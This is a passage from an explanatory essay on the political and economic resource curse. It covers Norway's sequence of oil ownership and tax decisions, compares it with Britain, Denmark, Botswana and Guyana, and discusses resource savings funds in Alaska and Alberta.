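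Very few countries have found 100 billion barrels. If the effect is proportional to size, a find of 10 billion barrels lowers the score by only about 2 points. The estimates also become less precise when Tsui measures oil per person. He suggests that rulers may care about the total rather than the amount per citizen, but the result could also depend on a few giant producers.

Later work has mostly asked how widely the finding applies. *Oil discoveries and democracy* uses the same peak dates but looks for different effects in different countries, since an average can hide the contrast between countries such as Venezuela and Norway. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political curse may exist only in some periods, such as the years after the price rises of the 1970s, or in some places. They point out that the United States and Canada industrialised with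 the help of resource revenue and remained democracies throughout.

### Disappointment before the first barrel

A large oil field usually takes six to eight years after discovery to come into production. Cust and Mihalyi found that problems often begin during these years, a pattern they call the presource curse, even though the time before the money arrives seems ideal for writing careful laws.

They studied 236 giant discoveries made since 1988 in 46 countries, each of at least 500 million barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas. As a benchmark, they used the five-year growth forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes for nearly every country. They then checked whether growth fell further short of the forecast after a discovery than in the same country's other years. It did, by 0.83 percentage points a year, which over five years leaves an economy about 4 per cent smaller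 than the forecast implied.

The shortfall was 1.35 points in countries with weak limits on executive power. In countries with strong limits it was 0.37 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Cust and Mihalyi measured these limits in 1980, before any of the discoveries, so money from the discoveries cannot have caused the difference in limits. The shortfall was also larger after a country's first or second giant discovery than after later ones, perhaps because a new producer has no experience and few rules.

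Ghana is one of their examples. It made major finds in 2007 and 2010, and *Natural Resource Discoveries Citizen Expectations and Household Decisions* quotes its president, John Kufuor, as saying that "with oil as a shot in the arm, we're going to fly". The IMF kept forecasting growth above 6 per cent, but actual growth fell below 4 per cent between 2014 and 2016. Governments in this position can borrow against future revenue while citizens press for a share of it. Cust and Mihalyi also found that countries with better IMF forecasts later received better credit scores, which may make borrowing easier. They cite research on São Tomé and Príncipe and on Madagascar, where the mere expectation of a major find led to pressure for more spending and to worse government.

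The method's main weakness is that growth may have fallen short because the forecasts were too high, not because the countries did badly. Cust and Mihalyi reply that forecasters who were too optimistic about oil would be wrong everywhere, yet there was no clear shortfall in well-governed countries. That doesn't rule out forecaster error, because forecasters may overrate oil projects most in the countries where projects are most often delayed. Across the whole sample, the gap between forecast and actual growth is statistically significant, but neither the rise in forecasts nor the fall in actual growth is significant on its own. In weakly governed countries, actual growth fell by about 0.8 points, but that estimate is only marginally significant. A direct test of whether the shortfall shrinks as limits on the executive grow was inconclusive. The study also found no lasting loss of growth over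 fifteen years or more. It is therefore better evidence that expectations exceed results than that a discovery makes a country poorer.

### An experiment in Mozambique

The same thing happened after Mozambique's gas finds of 2009 and 2010. The IMF forecast average growth of 7.8 per cent for 2012 to 2016, but growth was 3.3 per cent by the end of that period. In 2017, with the large northern gas fields still undeveloped, economists ran an experiment in Cabo Delgado, the province off whose coast the gas lies. The experiment, described in *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?* (Armand, Coutts and colleagues, 2020), tested whether telling people about the coming money changes what leaders and citizens do.

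They drew 206 communities at random from a list of polling places and sorted them into groups of four that resembled one another. Within each group they assigned the communities by lot:

- In 50 communities, only the local leader received the information. These village and neighbourhood chiefs are the lowest rank of the state, which pays them.
- In 101 communities, the leader and the citizens both received it, through public meetings and visits to people's homes. About half of these communities also held discussions on how to spend future gas revenue.
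- The other 55 communities received nothing and served as the control group.

To limit the spread of information, the team gave the same treatment to rural communities within 3 kilometres of each other.

The provincial government, religious councils and several charities backed the campaign. It explained what the law entitled local people to, including jobs and local investment, and cited an IMF estimate that the gas could bring in 500 billion dollars in tax by 2045. Since few people could read well, facilitators spoke in local languages and, in the public meetings, actors performed a short play about a family that hears of the discovery on the radio. An earlier paper, *Using information to break the political resource curse in natural gas* (Armand, Costa and colleagues, 2019), reports that the meetings presented Norway and Botswana as good examples and Nigeria as a bad one. The campaign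 came early, when people knew little about how much revenue there would be or who would receive it, and the government had not yet decided how to share it with local authorities.

The researchers measured behaviour as well as opinions. To detect elite capture, where leaders keep benefits intended for everyone, they gave each leader 400 meticais (about 6 dollars) to buy food for a community meeting and checked how much he spent. To measure mobilisation, they offered to add 50 per cent to whatever a community raised for a project of its own. They measured violence using two international databases of reported events.

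| Outcome | Control group | Only leaders informed | Leaders and citizens informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the food money the leader kept | 23% | 14 points higher | No effect |
| Citizens who attended a community meeting in the past year | 89% | No clear effect | 4 points higher |
| Citizens' contributions to the community project | 30 meticais on average | No clear effect | 48% higher |
| Communities with a violent event within 5 km | 6 to 13%, depending on the database | No clear effect | 5 to 9 points lower |

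Leaders also contacted other politicians more often when only they knew about the gas. In these communities, citizens offered relatively more for a meeting with the district administrator and relatively less for a course in poultry farming. Armand and colleagues interpret this as a shift from productive work towards seeking favours. They expected leaders who foresee a windfall to tighten their hold on power when nobody is monitoring them. The leaders may also have felt more important because the campaign had singled them out, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The discussions about spending had no measurable effect beyond that of the information.

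The result on violence matters most because extremist groups began attacking civilians in the province in October 2017, just as the fieldwork was ending. But violent events were rare, and the difference between informing leaders alone and informing everyone was not statistically clear. The campaign did not change how many people thought violence could be justified. Some of the results on favour-seeking do not hold once the researchers adjust for the many outcomes they tested. The findings on the food money and on contributions to the project are more reliable, but they concern a few dollars over a few months.

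Pierson's work raises the problem that an early tax has no beneficiaries to defend it until it pays out. In the Cabo Delgado experiment, however, information alone made citizens somewhat more active before there was any gas money to defend. Informing people costs much less than paying them in advance, although going to one more meeting is much less demanding than defending a tax against an oil company.

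Citizens who attended the campaign's meetings were also more likely to believe that the gas would benefit their household, and Armand and colleagues think this may have made joining an armed group less attractive. If so, the effect could reverse when the benefits fail to appear. By 2025 researchers were looking for ways to reintegrate people displaced within the same province, according to IGC's *Conflict management and social integration in Mozambique* (2025). Bofin (2026), in *Peter Bofin on threats to Mozambique’s fragile LNG investments*, still described the economy as fragile and doubted that the country could protect its gas projects. He works for ACLED, whose database supplied part of the evidence on violence.

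### Whether savings funds change how governments spend

Many governments put part of their resource revenue into a fund so that public spending does not rise and fall with the oil price. *Natural Resource Funds and Their Stabilization Function* (Dymitrowska, 2026) reviews 21 studies of whether this works. Some conclude that funds steady public finances, some that they do so only under certain political conditions, and others that they achieve little. Sugawara (2014) has the largest sample of countries, covering 68 countries and 32 funds. Taguchi and Ganbayar (2022) covers 41 countries and 54 funds. Both studies report that funds help, and both assume that a fund needs at least five years to show results.

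The studies measure different things, so a country could do well in one and badly in another, and no single figure sums up the results. Sugawara measured swings in the spending that governments can freely adjust. Taguchi and Ganbayar measured how far each year's total spending departed from its average. Bagattini gave countries up to six points a year for achievements such as a balanced budget and falling debt.

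*Emergence of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Carpantier and Vermeulen, 2014) compared 20 countries that set up a fund between 1998 and 2008 with about 100 that did not. Autocracies and countries that had spent little on education were more likely to create one. Carpantier and Vermeulen suspect that an autocrat may treat a fund as a private savings account. Many of the new funds were also small compared with the windfall they could have managed. If badly governed countries are more likely to create funds, a simple comparison of countries with and without them will make funds look less useful than they are.

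These studies also provide little evidence about funds set up before the money comes. Carpantier and Vermeulen attribute the wave of new funds to the rise in commodity prices that began in the late 1990s, so many governments acted when the windfall was already visible. The five-year allowance in the two large studies concerns a fund's age, not whether the government created it before or after the money came. Some advisers warn against setting up a fund before there is revenue to put into it.

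### Timing apart from the quality of government

None of these studies compares early laws with late ones in countries with similarly capable governments. Guriev and colleagues used the dates of price rises, while Tsui, like Cust and Mihalyi, used the dates of discoveries. In Mozambique, all the informed communities heard about the gas within the same two months, so the experiment could not test whether the campaign would have worked as well, or better, after revenue had started to flow. The date of a discovery is fairly close to random, but governments choose whether to legislate before or after it, and capable governments probably choose differently from incapable ones.

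The evidence shows that a country's institutions at the time of discovery matter. The democracies in Tsui's study stayed democratic, and Cust and Mihalyi found a clear shortfall in growth only where limits on the executive had been weak beforehand. This supports having courts, elections and parliamentary control in place before oil is found, and it is most relevant to who may change the terms later. Copying Norway's tax law early would not fix a country's bad government. The evidence also does not show whether a tax rate chosen before the discovery does better than one chosen ten years after it.

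The presource curse is a reason not to put off all decisions until production starts, because a government may already be borrowing and making promises before then. Rules on debt and on what officials are allowed to promise therefore seem to be needed sooner than a tax rate, since a tax raises no money until there is something to sell.

A proper test of timing would need countries that passed their oil laws early for reasons unrelated to the quality of their governments. For example, a country might have inherited a colonial mining code that happened to cover oil nobody had yet found. Without many such cases, researchers have to rely on the histories of individual countries, which at least show which part of the oil regime came first and what later governments did to it.

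## How Norway, Denmark, Britain, Botswana and Guyana set their terms for oil and diamonds

Norway is the standard example of a country that handled oil well, so the order of its decisions matters. Parliament made the state the owner of Norway's North Sea oil in 1963, three years before anyone drilled a well there, though Huang and Manning date the claim to 1967. Norway imposed a heavy tax only in 1975, after the price of oil had quadrupled.

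### Ownership and the first licences

In October 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum asked the Norwegian government for the sole right to look for oil on the country's whole continental shelf, the seabed that extends from its coast. Norway had no rules for such a request, because nobody had ever hoped to find oil on the mainland. *The Norwegian State's Relationship to the International Oil Companies* (Nore, 1979) quotes a civil servant who said officials turned Phillips down for this reason. But according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Final rejection* (2019), Phillips kept reminding the ministry that it had never had a proper reply, until an official lost patience in September 1986 and wrote that the application was "hereby finally rejected".

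In 1962 Denmark gave the shipowner A. P. Møller a 50-year concession with exclusive rights to the whole Danish shelf. Offshore Norge, the Norwegian industry association, contrasts this with Norway's refusal to negotiate with single companies.

Norway then settled who owned the oil. The government declared sovereignty over the shelf by royal decree on 31 May 1963 and presented a bill the same day, which parliament passed two weeks later. The act gave the state the right to all natural resources in or under the seabed and allowed the government to license Norwegian or foreign companies to exploit them, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Norway declares sovereignty over continental shelf*. It extended a familiar rule, since Norwegian law already required businesses to obtain a concession before developing natural resources on land. Britain did much the same in 1964, following its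 1934 law on the small onshore oil industry, according to Nelsen (1992), *Explaining Petroleum Policy in Britain and Norway, 1962-90*.

How much of the seabed Norway owned depended on where its border with Britain lay. A deep trench runs along the Norwegian coast, and on one reading of international law the Norwegian shelf ended there. Norway insisted on a border halfway between the two coasts, and Britain agreed in 1965. Nore thinks Britain gave way partly because it was in a hurry to start drilling and a court case would have taken years. All of Norway's oil and gas fields when he wrote lay in waters that Britain could have disputed. Britain would probably have argued much harder a few years later, when everyone knew what was there. This is the clearest gain Norway made by acting while the value of the seabed was still unknown.

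Norway's government set its first licence terms by decree in April 1965. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *First licensing terms specified* (2019), an act of parliament would have taken too long, and provisional rules would be easier to change if companies found oil. Civil servants took the design from Britain and, after consulting the companies, made each part slightly milder because the British waters looked more promising. Norway asked for a royalty of 10 per cent of the value of production, against 12.5 per cent in Britain, and offered larger areas for lower fees. It put 278 of the 315 seabed blocks in its sector of the shelf on offer, according to Oilfield Technology. Gjerde's *Rows over royalties* reports that the American company Amoco paid 15,000 kroner in licence fees in 1966.

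The companies also paid ordinary company tax. Sources disagree about the rate. Lund gives 41.8 per cent for 1965, Gjerde, in *Tax protest from Amoco*, gives 50 per cent, and Kvadsheim, in *New tax regime*, gives 49 per cent for the years before 1972. The disagreement makes only a modest difference to the state's share of profit. In Kvadsheim's example, a field costs 100 million kroner and yields oil worth 150 million, a profit of 50 million. The royalty takes 15 million, and company tax applies to the remaining 35 million. The state's share of the original profit is 59 per cent at Lund's rate and 65 per cent at Gjerde's. On a poor field the royalty alone could exceed the profit.

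Norway may have been able to ask for more. Nore notes that the oil companies valued the North Sea for its stable governments and its closeness to European customers, at a time when transport made up about 30 per cent of the cost of Europe's imported oil. The companies would have paid extra for both, but the Norwegian negotiators could not know how much. The large international companies still controlled most of the world's oil and rarely accepted tougher terms anywhere. Britain had more bargaining power but also had reasons not to use it. It needed secure oil, was short of foreign currency and, Nelsen adds, did not want to set an example for the Middle Eastern governments that British oil companies dealt with.

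### From Ekofisk to the special tax

In December 1969 Phillips, the company that had failed to get the whole shelf, struck oil at Ekofisk, which turned out to be a giant field. In that year's licensing round, Norway had begun to ask for a direct stake. Some of those agreements gave the state a fixed percentage of the profit once the companies had earned back their investment.

In 1972 the Norwegian government created a state oil company, Statoil, and a directorate to provide technical advice. It also replaced the flat royalty on oil with a scale that rose with production from 8 to 16 per cent. *Norway's petroleum history*, by Norwegian Petroleum, records that the state claimed half of every new licence. Nelsen reports that this share could rise to 85 per cent for very large fields.

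The companies had to pay the state's share of the exploration costs. Kvadsheim compares this to a right to buy half of someone's lottery ticket after it has won. Suppose exploration costs 20 million kroner and has an even chance of leading to a profit of 50 million after tax. A company on its own loses 20 million or gains 30 million, an average gain of 5 million. If Statoil can join after a success, the company still loses the full 20 million when it finds nothing. When it finds oil, Statoil refunds 10 million of the cost and takes 25 million of the profit, so the company gains 15 million. On average it loses 2.5 million and should not explore. Iran had made a similar agreement with the Italian state company ENI in 1957, and Nore treats such joint ventures as the basis of the Norwegian system.

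All this came before the oil price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. In January 1974 the government appointed a committee on its oil revenue. Using the economists' concept of rent, the committee concluded that the income from the resource itself, "and especially the unexpected new addition to this income", belonged to the resource's owner, the state. A report to parliament from the same session called the oil "the property of the Norwegian people". The 1963 act contained nothing about tax rates, but it gave the government its best argument for raising them.

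Norway's parliament passed the Petroleum Tax Act in June 1975, with only Anders Lange's small anti-tax party opposed. The act added a special tax of 25 per cent on net income to a company tax of 50.8 per cent, so the state took 75.8 per cent of each additional krone of profit. It also let the government set the price at which companies had to value their oil for tax, whatever they had sold it for. Otherwise a company could sell oil at a low price to its own refinery abroad and report the profit there. Norway had already faced a similar problem as an importer, since the big companies had long charged it the full list price for crude and the state had been unable to stop them.

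### Whether the 1965 terms bound the state

Phillips, Shell, the Italian company Agip and Norsk Hydro protested that the tax rates agreed in 1965 were binding, at least for a period. Norsk Hydro's support for the foreign companies was unexpected, because the Norwegian state by then owned most of its shares. The government replied that the companies had received only licences on specific terms, and that the 1965 parliament could not have promised to keep a tax rate for ever.

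The companies could not move the Ekofisk field, but they could refuse to start new projects. Chevron did not apply in the next licensing round. Amoco stopped work on the South-East Tor field, for which it had already acquired a steel platform base, and announced that the new tax made the field unprofitable. South-East Tor was still undeveloped in 2020, although oil prices had at times been far higher than in 1975, so the field was probably poor to begin with. Amoco also had an interest in blaming the tax. Gjerde reports no other withdrawals in response to the 1975 act.

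The companies did better when they went to court over royalties. The 1965 rules let them pay every six months, within three months of the end of each period. The 1972 rules required payment every quarter within 30 days, and from 1977 the government applied them to the old licences too. The companies lost the interest they had been earning by holding the money longer. In 1982 Phillips and eight other companies sued. They won in the district court, on appeal and, on 19 December 1985, in the Supreme Court. The state had to repay more than 140 million kroner plus costs. The ministry itself had recommended caution in applying the new rules to old licences.

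The government had chosen a decree in 1965 because decrees are easy to amend. The amendment was valid for new licences, but the courts would not let the state enforce the new payment dates against companies that already held licences. The state could raise its share of the profits by tens of percentage points through a general tax law, yet it had to pay compensation for moving a payment date. This suggests that the legal form of a term in a public claim today can matter more than its size.

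The government repeated the mistake on a larger scale. A new Petroleum Act in 1985 changed how companies calculated the royalty on existing fields, and Phillips alone demanded about 5 billion kroner. The ministry's lawyers thought the companies had a very strong case. In July 1990 the energy minister, Eivind Reiten, signalled that the ministry would look unfavourably on Phillips's future licence applications if it continued. Phillips settled for 221 million kroner and a return to the earlier method of calculation. The threat was hardly consistent with the rule of law, but it was effective. Norway never auctioned its licences and let officials choose among applicants, so a company that wanted new fields had a reason not to press its claims over old ones too hard.

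The state won a later case. In 2013 the ministry cut the tariffs for transport in Norway's network of undersea gas pipelines, and four investment companies that had recently bought about 45 per cent of the network estimated their loss at 15 billion kroner. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2018-1258-A* (2018), the judge who gave the leading opinion rejected their claim because the ministry had the power to set tariffs, had long aimed to give pipeline owners a real return of about 7 per cent and no more, and had cut tariffs only for new transport contracts. Investors have less to complain about when a government changes prices under a power it had openly reserved before they invested.

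Unlike some governments, Norway has never nationalised its oil industry. Stortingets utredningsseksjon's *Spørsmål om adgangen til å trekke tilbake utvinningslisenser og erstatningsansvar* (2020), a note by the Norwegian parliament's research unit, describes the power to withdraw a production licence as narrow and says that the state had never used it. Companies could therefore be fairly sure of keeping their fields, even though their tax rate might change.

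### How the tax rate settled at 78 per cent

After the Iranian revolution of 1979 pushed prices up again, Norway's parliament raised the special tax to 35 per cent, which brought the total to 85.8 per cent. By 1984 Amoco was saying publicly that companies needed an oil price of 40 dollars a barrel under this tax, 10 dollars more than the price at the time. The government kept its terms until the market collapsed and North Sea oil fell to 10 dollars on 2 April 1986. In August it proposed a special tax of 30 per cent, no royalty on new fields, and faster deductions for investment. Foreign companies no longer had to pay the state's exploration costs in new licences.

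In 1992 Norway's parliament cut the general company tax to 28 per cent and raised the special tax to 50 per cent, a total of 78 per cent. It has kept the total near that level ever since, raising the special tax whenever it lowered the general one. According to World Oil, oil companies were still asking in 2003 for the special tax to be cut to 25 per cent. Norway kept the rate but improved its treatment of losses, and Lund counts more than 50 companies between 2007 and 2011, up from 30 at the start of the decade. The increase began in 2003, while the oil price was still low, but prices rose steeply afterwards, so the reform cannot explain all of the growth.

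| Year | Decision in Norway | Part of the regime | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Parliament makes the state the owner of the seabed's resources | Ownership | Early |
| 1965 | Licences carry a 10% royalty and ordinary company tax | Rate | Early |
| 1965 | Parliament keeps its power over later tax rates | Power to change the terms | Early |
| 1972 | State takes half of each new licence; royalty on oil becomes 8–16% | Ownership and rate | Late for Ekofisk, early for fields not yet found |
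| 1975 | Special tax of 25% brings the total to 75.8% | Rate | Late |
| 1980 | Special tax rises to 35%, total 85.8% | Rate | Late |
| 1986 | Special tax falls to 30%, total 80.8% | Rate | Late |
| 1990 | Parliament creates a savings fund | Use of the money | Late |
| 1992 | Special tax of 50% and company tax of 28%, total 78% | Rate | Late |

The totals overstate what companies paid on average, since companies could exempt part of their profit from the special tax in proportion to their investment. But the totals are a fair measure of the state's share of a windfall, because a higher price raises profit without more investment, so the exemption doesn't grow.

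Norway kept its early terms on ownership and parliament's power to tax, but the government replaced the mild early rate within ten years. It could do so because it had not promised to keep that rate.

### The same tax in Britain

Britain followed almost the same sequence. The state owned the oil from the start, and its first licences had mild terms. In 1973 a parliamentary committee criticised the government for not reviewing them while other countries, particularly Norway, were changing theirs. In 1975 the Labour government, with Conservative support, introduced the Petroleum Revenue Tax, which was charged on each field's profits separately, initially at 45 per cent. The British and Norwegian governments kept in touch about their plans. In a written answer in Hansard (*HC Deb 30 June 1975 vol 894 c315W*), a minister described Britain's total share as at least comparable with Norway's and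 "probably a little higher".

The British National Oil Corporation, also created in 1975, was the equivalent of Statoil. It received a 51 per cent share of each new licence, and the government persuaded companies to give it a formal 51 per cent share of their existing licences, which covered more than 800 blocks. In practice, its share of the existing licences entitled it to 51 per cent of the oil produced and a vote, but no veto, on the committees that ran the fields.

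Nelsen found that Britain was less able to drive a hard bargain with existing licence holders, because development was further ahead in the British sector and companies there were more entrenched and less willing to give up rights they already had. Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain would predict the opposite, since those companies had already sunk more money. But the British government wanted oil quickly, and this weakened its bargaining position more than the companies' immovable platforms weakened theirs.

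Britain's regime was also much less durable than Norway's. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government sold the state's oil assets and dismantled the corporation. Norway's Conservatives, who came to power in 1981, trimmed Statoil's finances but kept the state in the oil business. In 1984 the largest parties agreed to move more than half of Statoil's licence shares into direct state ownership, and Lund credits this compromise with years of stability.

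Nelsen attributes the difference to ideology and to which groups had a stake in state involvement. Norwegian shipowners, manufacturers, trade unions and fishermen had pressed the government for contracts, jobs or compensation, and the civil service was used to running parts of the economy. Britain had fewer such groups, they had less influence, and its officials preferred to keep their distance from industry. This history fits well with Pierson's argument that a law survives if it creates a group of people who will defend it.

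Britain raised the Petroleum Revenue Tax to 75 per cent by 1983, abolished it for new fields in 1993 and set the rate to zero in 2016. Since 2022 it has taxed oil windfalls with a separate levy.

### Renegotiation in Denmark and Botswana

Denmark had to negotiate for terms that Norway could set by law. Its sole concession gave the state a modest royalty and let one company, Møller, decide where and when to drill. In 1981, when oil prices were near their peak, the government got Møller to agree to hand back most of the area in stages, so that it could offer licences to others. A special tax on oil profits followed in 1982, but its allowances were so generous that it raised little for two decades. In 2003 the state obtained 20 per cent of the profits of Møller's consortium until 2012 and a 20 per cent stake in the concession after that. In return it extended the concession by 30 years, to 2042,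 and promised compensation for certain later tax changes.

A government that gives away too much early can recover some of it, but Denmark took four decades to do so, even though the rent had become visible long before 2003. Because the company already held an exclusive right, Denmark had to offer something for its consent. In return for the new share, it granted an extension and accepted a restriction on its own power to tax.

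Botswana did better with diamonds. When it became independent in 1966, tribes owned the mineral rights in their areas. The Mines and Minerals Act of 1967 transferred those rights to the state. That same year, geologists from De Beers, the company that dominated the world's diamond trade, found the large Orapa deposit in the territory of the Bangwato, the people of President Seretse Khama. Because his group gave up the richest rights, other groups had less reason to see the law as a grab. If the tribes had kept their rights, the new mines might have set one part of the country against the rest.

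Botswana's government began with 15 per cent of the mining company it formed with De Beers and raised its stake to 50 per cent in 1975. It had two advantages that Denmark lacked. De Beers wanted to open more mines in the country, so it needed the government's goodwill. De Beers also kept diamond prices high by controlling the supply, so it needed to keep major producers from selling on their own. Later agreements moved De Beers's sales operations from London to Gaborone and let Botswana sell part of the output itself. The latest, signed in 2025, increases the portion Botswana can sell and extends the mining licences to 2054.

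Botswana settled ownership of its diamonds when they were discovered and repeatedly improved its rate afterwards, each time with De Beers's agreement. But the partnership has also made the state as dependent on the diamond market as De Beers is.

### Guyana's stabilisation clause

ExxonMobil found oil off Guyana in 2015, and in June 2016 the government signed a new agreement with the company and its partners, Hess and the Chinese-owned Nexen, to replace one from 1999. Oil prices were low at the time, and Guyana had never produced oil.

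The companies pay Guyana a royalty of 2 per cent. They may use up to 75 per cent of each year's production to recover their costs, and they split the rest equally with the state. When cost recovery reaches that limit, the state receives half of the remaining 25 per cent plus the royalty, or 14.5 per cent of the value of the oil. The state also pays the companies' income tax out of its own share.

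The terms improve for Guyana once the companies have recovered their initial investment. At 80 dollars a barrel and costs of 20 dollars, the state gets 30 dollars as its half of the profit and 1.60 dollars in royalty, or 53 per cent of the rent. Norway's 78 per cent rate would yield 46.80 dollars.

Norway's 1965 terms were mild too. Guyana's agreement differs in having a stabilisation clause, which bars the government from changing the agreement without the companies' consent. If a new law makes the companies worse off, for example by taxing them another 10 dollars a barrel, the government has to make up the loss in some other way. Contracts elsewhere may contain only one of these two protections, either keeping the old rules in force for the company or letting the state change them if it compensates the company. Denmark's 2003 promise was of the second kind.

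By 2022 ExxonMobil estimated the recoverable oil and gas at about 11 billion barrels. Successive governments have called the terms poor but declined to reopen the agreement, arguing that breaking contracts deters investors. In 2023 Guyana introduced a model contract for new areas with a 10 per cent royalty, a 10 per cent company tax and a lower limit on cost recovery. The consortium with the giant fields is grandfathered under the old terms.

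Defenders of the 2016 agreement point out that Guyana had no oil industry and that Venezuela claims a large part of its territory. A state without a record of keeping its promises may have to put them in writing to attract any investors. This is a fair argument for some protection, but a weaker one for a contract signed after a major discovery, when much of the exploration risk had gone. The government could have tied its share to the price or to the companies' return, as Angola did, and then protected that formula. This would have given investors certainty while letting the public share rise with the size of the find.

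### What Norway's success rested on

All five states had early ownership in some form, but only Botswana came close to Norway's result, so early ownership does not explain why Norway did better than the others. It did secure the border before anyone knew what the fields were worth, and it let the government present a steep tax as the owner collecting its due. Norway's more distinctive early decisions were to refuse anyone exclusive rights and to keep parliament's power to tax.

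The oil price shock accounts for most of Norway's tax rate. Lund notes that Norwegian tax rates moved with the oil price until 1986, and Britain, with a different political climate, introduced a very similar tax in 1975, the same year as Norway. Judging by the 1972 terms, Norway without the shock would have had a larger state stake in new fields, a somewhat higher royalty and ordinary company tax on the rest. Nore reconstructed what the state and the companies expected at each licensing round from 1965 to 1974, and concluded that Norway increased its share of the rent while leaving the companies' expected rate of return almost intact. The state was mainly taking gains that the companies had not counted on when they invested, which is why so few of them left.

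Sunk investment helped governments get better terms, but less than the theory suggests. It kept Phillips at Ekofisk in 1975. However, Britain had more of it and gained no more from existing licences, and Guyana still cannot raise its share even though its consortium has spent tens of billions of dollars there. The prospect of new licences seems to have influenced companies at least as much as the platforms they had already built, as the 1990 settlement shows.

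The role of the civil service is harder to judge. Norway's officials knew little about oil in 1965 and copied the British rules, so their skill cannot explain the early decisions. Officials' skill is easier to see in how they collected the tax. In 1988 Amoco sued over a tax demand of 130 million kroner. The tax office had made the demand after finding that the company's Norwegian subsidiary was financed almost entirely by loans from its American parent, with only 1.7 per cent of its own capital, and deducted the interest from its profits. The court agreed with the tax office that no independent company could have borrowed on such terms. A country with the same tax rate and weaker auditors would have collected much less.

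Political agreement probably mattered more to the survival of Norway's tax than any of these. A nearly unanimous parliament passed the tax in 1975, and later governments of both left and right kept it. Britain shows what can happen to a similar regime without that agreement. Five countries are too few to measure how much each cause mattered, and Norway had all the favourable ones at once: a stable democracy, a border settled in its favour, a giant field and a fourfold price rise before it had extracted most of its oil.

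## Public funds and sharing rules created before the money arrived

A government can win a good share of an oil rent and still spend it all within a few years. In 1969 Alaska auctioned drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay for 900 million dollars, when its annual budget was about 100 million. By the mid-1970s it had spent the money, according to KTOO's *Alaska, Inc*. Cliff Groh, a lawyer who later worked on the state's dividend law, thinks the spending was reasonable because Alaska was a new, poor state that needed schools and other services. Many Alaskans thought politicians had wasted the money. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, Alaskans voted to put part of the next windfall out of politicians' reach. The Canadian province of Alberta set up a savings fund the same year.

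### Two savings funds from 1976

Alaska's constitution barred the legislature from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, so the state could not create a fund by ordinary law. A 1976 amendment made an exception, requiring at least 25 per cent of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments to go into a Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that earn an income, and that income goes to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Voters approved the amendment by 75,588 to 38,518, according to *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations* by the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund for the state.

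Supporters stressed the timing. Clark Gruening, a Democrat in the state House, reminded his colleagues that Alaskans had also talked of saving the 900 million dollars, but the state's needs had seemed overwhelming then. He said the state now had enough revenue for the next four or five years and could decide "while we're not under the gun". The journalist Dermot Cole quotes the debate in *Republican legislators wanted to ban stock market investments by the Permanent Fund* (2026). The House passed the proposal 36 to 1, and the one opponent feared that the pipeline would be late.

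The House bill also covered oil taxes. Cole (2026) recounts in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that the Senate removed the taxes from the bill on the last day of the session, and the House accepted the smaller version to avoid losing the fund. Three years later the Iranian revolution pushed up oil prices, and the fund missed many billions of dollars because the taxes had been left out. Cole adds that if the fund had received that money, voters might soon have amended the constitution to gain access to it.

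The House also rejected a Republican proposal to ban the fund from buying shares. American share prices had just fallen by nearly half, and the state had lost $5.6 million on an earlier investment. If the ban had passed, the fund could not have gained from the long rise in share prices that began in the 1980s. The legislators of 1976 wanted to save but could not know which investments would do well over the next fifty years, so they sensibly left that choice to later laws.

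Alberta created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund by an ordinary act, after its energy revenue had begun to surge. The act reserved 30 per cent of revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. In the first year this was 620 million Canadian dollars, and the province added 1.5 billion from its general budget. Alaska's first deposit, in February 1977, was 734,000 US dollars.

Alberta's rule did not last. When a recession hit in the early 1980s, the province began to spend the fund's investment income, and in 1983 it halved the share of revenue it saved. It stopped the deposits in 1987. The Government of Alberta's *The Evolution of Alberta’s Fiscal and Savings Policies, 1976 to Present* (2012) puts the fund at 12.7 billion Canadian dollars in 1985–86. The Government of Alberta's *Heritage Fund* puts it at 12.2 billion in March 2005, by which time the province had taken out 27.6 billion.

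| | Alaska | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Constitutional amendment | Ordinary act |
| Share of revenue saved | At least 25% of royalties; 50% on leases issued after 1979 | 30% of resource revenue, 15% from 1983, none from 1987; occasional deposits since |
| Investment income | US$51.4bn paid out and US$63.1bn kept by the end of 2025 | About C$30bn moved to the budget by 2012; kept in the fund since 2022–23 |
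| Size in 2026 | US$91.9bn | C$32.0bn |

Alaska has about 740,000 people and Alberta about five million, so the gap between their funds is much wider per person than in total, at roughly 124,000 US dollars for each Alaskan and 6,400 Canadian dollars for each Albertan. Unpublished's *Alberta's fund a cautionary tale for Carney's national sovereign wealth fund* estimates that less than 5 per cent of Alberta's resource revenue reached the fund.

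Alberta has begun to save again. The Government of Alberta's *Heritage Savings Trust Fund* sets a target of 250 billion dollars by 2050, and the law now requires the fund to keep its income unless a cabinet committee authorises a withdrawal. But the new deposits come from budget surpluses. The province put in 2.8 billion dollars for 2025–26, and by February 2026 its forecasts of resource revenue had fallen again, according to EnergyNow (2026).

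### Alaska's unprotected dividend

Alaska's clause on investment income let later legislatures decide how to use that income, and in 1980 the legislature voted to pay residents a dividend. The first version gave more to people who had lived in the state longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 every eligible resident received the same 1,000 dollars. The formula in state law takes 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the past five years, which is slightly more than one average year's income, and divides half of that amount equally among residents.

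In 2016 the formula produced about 1.36 billion dollars. Oil prices were low and the state was short of money, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Each resident received 1,022 dollars. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority but never voted to do so.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature send income to the dividend automatically, with no yearly vote for a governor to veto. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the 1976 exception covered money going into the fund, not money coming out. The dividend therefore needs a vote every year, like any other spending, and a governor can cut it. The court found almost no sign that anyone in 1976 had discussed guaranteeing a particular use of the income.

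Since then politicians have ignored the formula and set the amount during budget negotiations. It was 1,000 dollars in 2025, the lowest since 2020 (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 the state House approved 1,000 dollars plus 200 dollars for energy costs, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

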